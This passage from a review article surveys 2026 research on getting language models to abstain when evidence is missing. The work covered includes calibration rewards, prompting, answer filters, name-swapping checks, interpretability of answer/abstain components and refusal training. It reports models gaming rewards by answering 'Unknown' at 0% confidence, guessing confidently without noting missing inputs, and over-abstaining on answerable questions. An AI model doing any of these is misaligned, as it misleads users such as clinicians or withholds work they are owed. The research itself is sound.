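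Tan and colleagues saw this on a reading test in which they had randomly removed two sources from each question. The model trained with the doubled penalty was 10% accurate on the hardest questions and 53% on the easiest. The figures were 20% and 63% with the ordinary penalty, and 21% and 63% after training for accuracy alone. The ordinary penalty reduced accuracy by at most about two points on any of their four datasets. On a set of math problems, the model trained with it was well calibrated, whereas the model trained only for accuracy was overconfident.

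Some models trained with the faulty rewards answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. Tan and colleagues treat this as gaming the reward. They are right if the model could have found the answer, but "Unknown" is a good reply if the answer was in the removed sources. They leave open whether a model in that position should confidently state that it lacks information or guess with almost no confidence.

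But their reward can favor a guess over a report that the input is missing. After a failed X-ray upload, "Normal, 70% confident" earns 0.49 on average. If the grader accepts only "normal" or "abnormal" as right answers, "No image arrived" counts as wrong and can't earn more than 0. This kind of training would teach the assistant to give an honest probability without mentioning that the image is missing.

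### Announcing the payoffs

Developers who can't retrain a model can still use a prompt to encourage it to abstain. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) ask the model for a confidence level and tell it that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0.4. They also give it five principles, one of which is not to make assumptions without evidence. They base these partly on Timothy Williamson's knowledge norm, so the prompt partly tests whether stating a norm of assertion changes what a model asserts.

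They tested it on questions about obscure facts. Whenever a model abstained, they made it guess, to count how many of those questions it would have answered correctly. The table shows the results for GPT-5 mini.

| Method | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 97% | 53% | 1% |
| Told to say "I don't know" when uncertain | 29% | 22% | 53% |
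| I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 19% |
| Showing only the answers with the highest stated confidence | 56% | 32% | 18% |

The plain instruction to admit uncertainty made the model withhold more than half of the answers it would have got right. With the same instruction, Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2% of the questions. I-CALM avoided this excessive abstention. For GPT-5 mini, though, ranking the answers by stated confidence and hiding the bottom 44% worked slightly better than I-CALM, while I-CALM did better than ranking on Llama and a small Gemini model.

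The principles had a modest effect of their own. Without them, GPT-5 mini answered 68% of the questions and got 42% of those wrong.

The model did not calculate expected payoffs, and seems instead to respond to the general impression that abstaining is welcome. When Zong and colleagues raised the announced penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100, the model should have answered only when it was more than 99% sure, but its error rate stayed at about 42% (in a version without the principles). Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 reduced the error rate to 29%. Abstaining then earned more than any answer could, but the model still gave about two thirds as many right answers as before.

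### Choosing which answers to show

A developer can also leave the model's answers unchanged and decide separately which ones to show the user. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with reinforcement learning, using Qwen 3 14B and trivia questions.

For their simplest filter, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and measured how strongly it favored "True" over "False". They adjusted this score to match the model's accuracy on 500 other questions, and showed an answer only if the adjusted score was above a threshold. For a stronger filter, they trained a second copy of the model on 8,000 of the first one's answers to predict which were right. The table gives the results per 100 trivia questions, averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%.

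| Method | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 45.3 | 34.1 | 20.6 |
| Reinforcement learning (best of four variants) | 21.5 | 6.1 | 72.4 |
| Simple filter | 15.6 | 4.6 | 79.8 |
| Trained filter | 26.4 | 4.5 | 69.1 |

The trained filter let through about as many errors as the simple one and 11 more right answers. It still withheld a large share of the right answers the model could give, since the same model gave 45 when only the prompt restrained it. Reinforcement learning results varied so much between runs that Terven and colleagues could not show that any of their changes to it helped. The 12 reinforcement learning runs took almost 24 hours of computing, while training the filter three times took under 2.

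Part of the difficulty comes from the training method, which compares several replies to the same question and reinforces the ones that score above average. If every reply attempts an answer, a stricter threshold lowers all their scores equally, so the comparison doesn't change. The model can learn about the threshold only if it sometimes abstains. Jha and colleagues met the same obstacle with math problems.

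Neither filter checks the evidence. The trained filter takes a question and a proposed answer as input, and learns which kinds of question the model tends to get right. Like a penalty for wrong answers, it could therefore allow a likely guess about a scan the model hasn't seen.

### Changing the names

*Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether a document supports an answer. It starts from the idea that changing the names in the document should change the answer to match if the answer comes from the document, but not if it comes from the model's memory.

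Their program finds the dates and the names of people, places and organizations in the question and the documents. It replaces each with an invented one of the same type, using the same replacement throughout, and asks the model again. It does this three times with different replacements, changes any invented names in the answers back to the originals, and counts how many of the three answers match its answer to the original question. If fewer than two match, the program abstains.

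In one example, the question is what position the footballer Gareth Bale played in his final season. The passage mentions only that he spent much of his career as a winger. The model answered "winger" five times out of five, so a method based on consistency would accept the answer. When the program changed Bale's name, the model answered "winger" once and replied twice that it had no information.

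On a test with only unanswerable questions, GPT-5.1 abstained 5% of the time without Twin Worlds and 70% with it. On two sets of answerable questions, GPT-5.1 with Twin Worlds abstained less than 1% of the time and was slightly more accurate than without it. A competing check, which scores whether the documents contain enough information, abstained on 71% of the unanswerable questions but also on half of one answerable set.

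Nguyen and colleagues also collected 200 unanswerable cases in which the model's answers were consistent and the documents appeared sufficient. Twin Worlds abstained on 71% of them, a consistency check on 9% and the sufficiency check on 11%. The last two figures are low largely because the researchers picked cases that those checks would miss. The 71% is more informative because it shows that a model can be confident in an answer the documents don't support, and that Twin Worlds can often detect this.

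The test can pass unsupported guesses. If an assistant replies "normal" whenever an X-ray is missing, changing the patient's name won't change the reply, so all three new answers will match the first and the guess will get a perfect score. A wrong date copied accurately from a letter will also pass. The test can also reject true answers that rest on background knowledge, because it deliberately keeps the model from using what it knows about the names. It needs named things to replace, so it doesn't work on math problems, and it runs the model four times for every question.

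### Inside the model

Several of these results suggest that models detect missing information and answer anyway. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), from the same group as Twin Worlds, looked for the cause in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Just before a model starts to write, it scores every possible first word. The researchers compared the highest score for a word that begins an abstention, such as "Unsure", with the highest score for any other word. In 98% of cases, which score was higher correctly predicted whether the model would answer.

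A language model processes its input in a series of layers, each containing many small components that push the model toward answering or abstaining. By learning which components they could switch off without harm, the researchers found a small set that mattered most, typically about 5% of the total. Components that favor answering tended to be in earlier layers. Those that favor abstaining were mostly in the last fifth of the layers and were often too weak to reverse the earlier push toward answering.

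When the researchers amplified the answering components tenfold, the models almost stopped abstaining on answerable questions, but amplifying the abstaining components a thousandfold still didn't stop the models from answering unanswerable ones. The label "answering component" is rough, since removing these components also made the models answer more. This happened because the components help to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

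The researchers then trained a small program to use these components to decide whether the model should answer. Its decisions were right 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models' own. Although the paper's subtitle is about why models hallucinate instead of abstaining, most of the gain came from fewer wrong abstentions, which fell from 32% of answerable questions to 13%. The models had answered 30% of the unanswerable questions. The two kinds of question carry equal weight in these averages, so the program must still have allowed answers to about 25% of the unanswerable ones.

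### Refusing for the right reason

A model can also learn to refuse without learning to notice what is missing. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models 900 questions that could not be answered from the accompanying images. Some had false premises, and others were vague, subjective or dependent on missing context. The table shows how often each model refused before and after supervised training on 10,000 examples, with and without an instruction to refuse when the image lacks evidence.

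| Model | Untrained | Untrained, with instruction | Trained | Trained, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 2B | 14% | 41% | 88% | 99.7% |
| InternVL3 8B | 27% | 65% | 90% | 98.3% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL 7B | 35% | 65% | 95% | 99.9% |

These rates are less impressive than they look because up to 31% of the trained models' replies both refused and tried to answer. Another training method, based on preferences between replies, raised this figure to 33%. If a reply says the image is insufficient but then gives a diagnosis, a doctor may well remember the diagnosis.

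It is also unclear how many correct answers the models lose through this training. The trained models never refused to describe an image, and their scores on a general exam with pictures hardly changed. But neither test includes questions that resemble the unanswerable ones and can be answered from the image, where over-abstention would most likely appear.

Other results suggest that refusal partly reflects a general willingness to refuse. Telling the smallest model to refuse questions it "should not" answer, without mentioning evidence, raised its refusals by 41 points, compared with 27 points for the instruction about evidence. Moving an instruction from before the question to after it changed whether the models answered in 14–24% of cases, even with the same image and question. Suresh and colleagues also raised refusals by 1 to 15 points by adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal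 activity. They derived the pattern from the average difference in activity between questions the model refused and questions it answered.

The models mostly gave the right type of reason for refusing. When the instruction about evidence came first, 77–86% of the untrained models' refusals cited a problem with the evidence. But the automated grader put insufficient images, false premises and ambiguous questions in a single category, and it did not have to check that the stated problem was the real one. If a model attributed its refusal to blur when the image was sharp but showed the wrong part of the body, the reply would still count, and a doctor who relied on it would repeat a good scan instead of ordering the one needed.

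Methods that work from outside the model give even less help in finding out what went wrong. A filter can only replace an answer with a standard "I don't know", and Twin Worlds does not try to determine whether the documents or the model caused a mismatch. Finding the cause takes something else, such as a check for the file or training like Ahmed and colleagues' on blank and mismatched images.

### New kinds of missing evidence

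Developers can't anticipate every way in which evidence will be missing, so training has to carry over to cases it didn't include. The program that reads a model's components did well in a mild test of this. On two sets of questions it had not seen, it beat the models' own decisions in all 24 comparisons, by 7 points on average. Terven and colleagues' filter did worse. They trained it on trivia and tested it on questions that people had typed into a search engine, and 43% of the answers it showed were wrong. A program that never answered would have scored higher under their scoring rule.

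Both of those tests varied the questions more than the kind of missing information. Aggarwal's small model generalized further, from dice and jars to stock prices, but Chen and colleagues' model got better at recognizing black screens and worse at recognizing silence.
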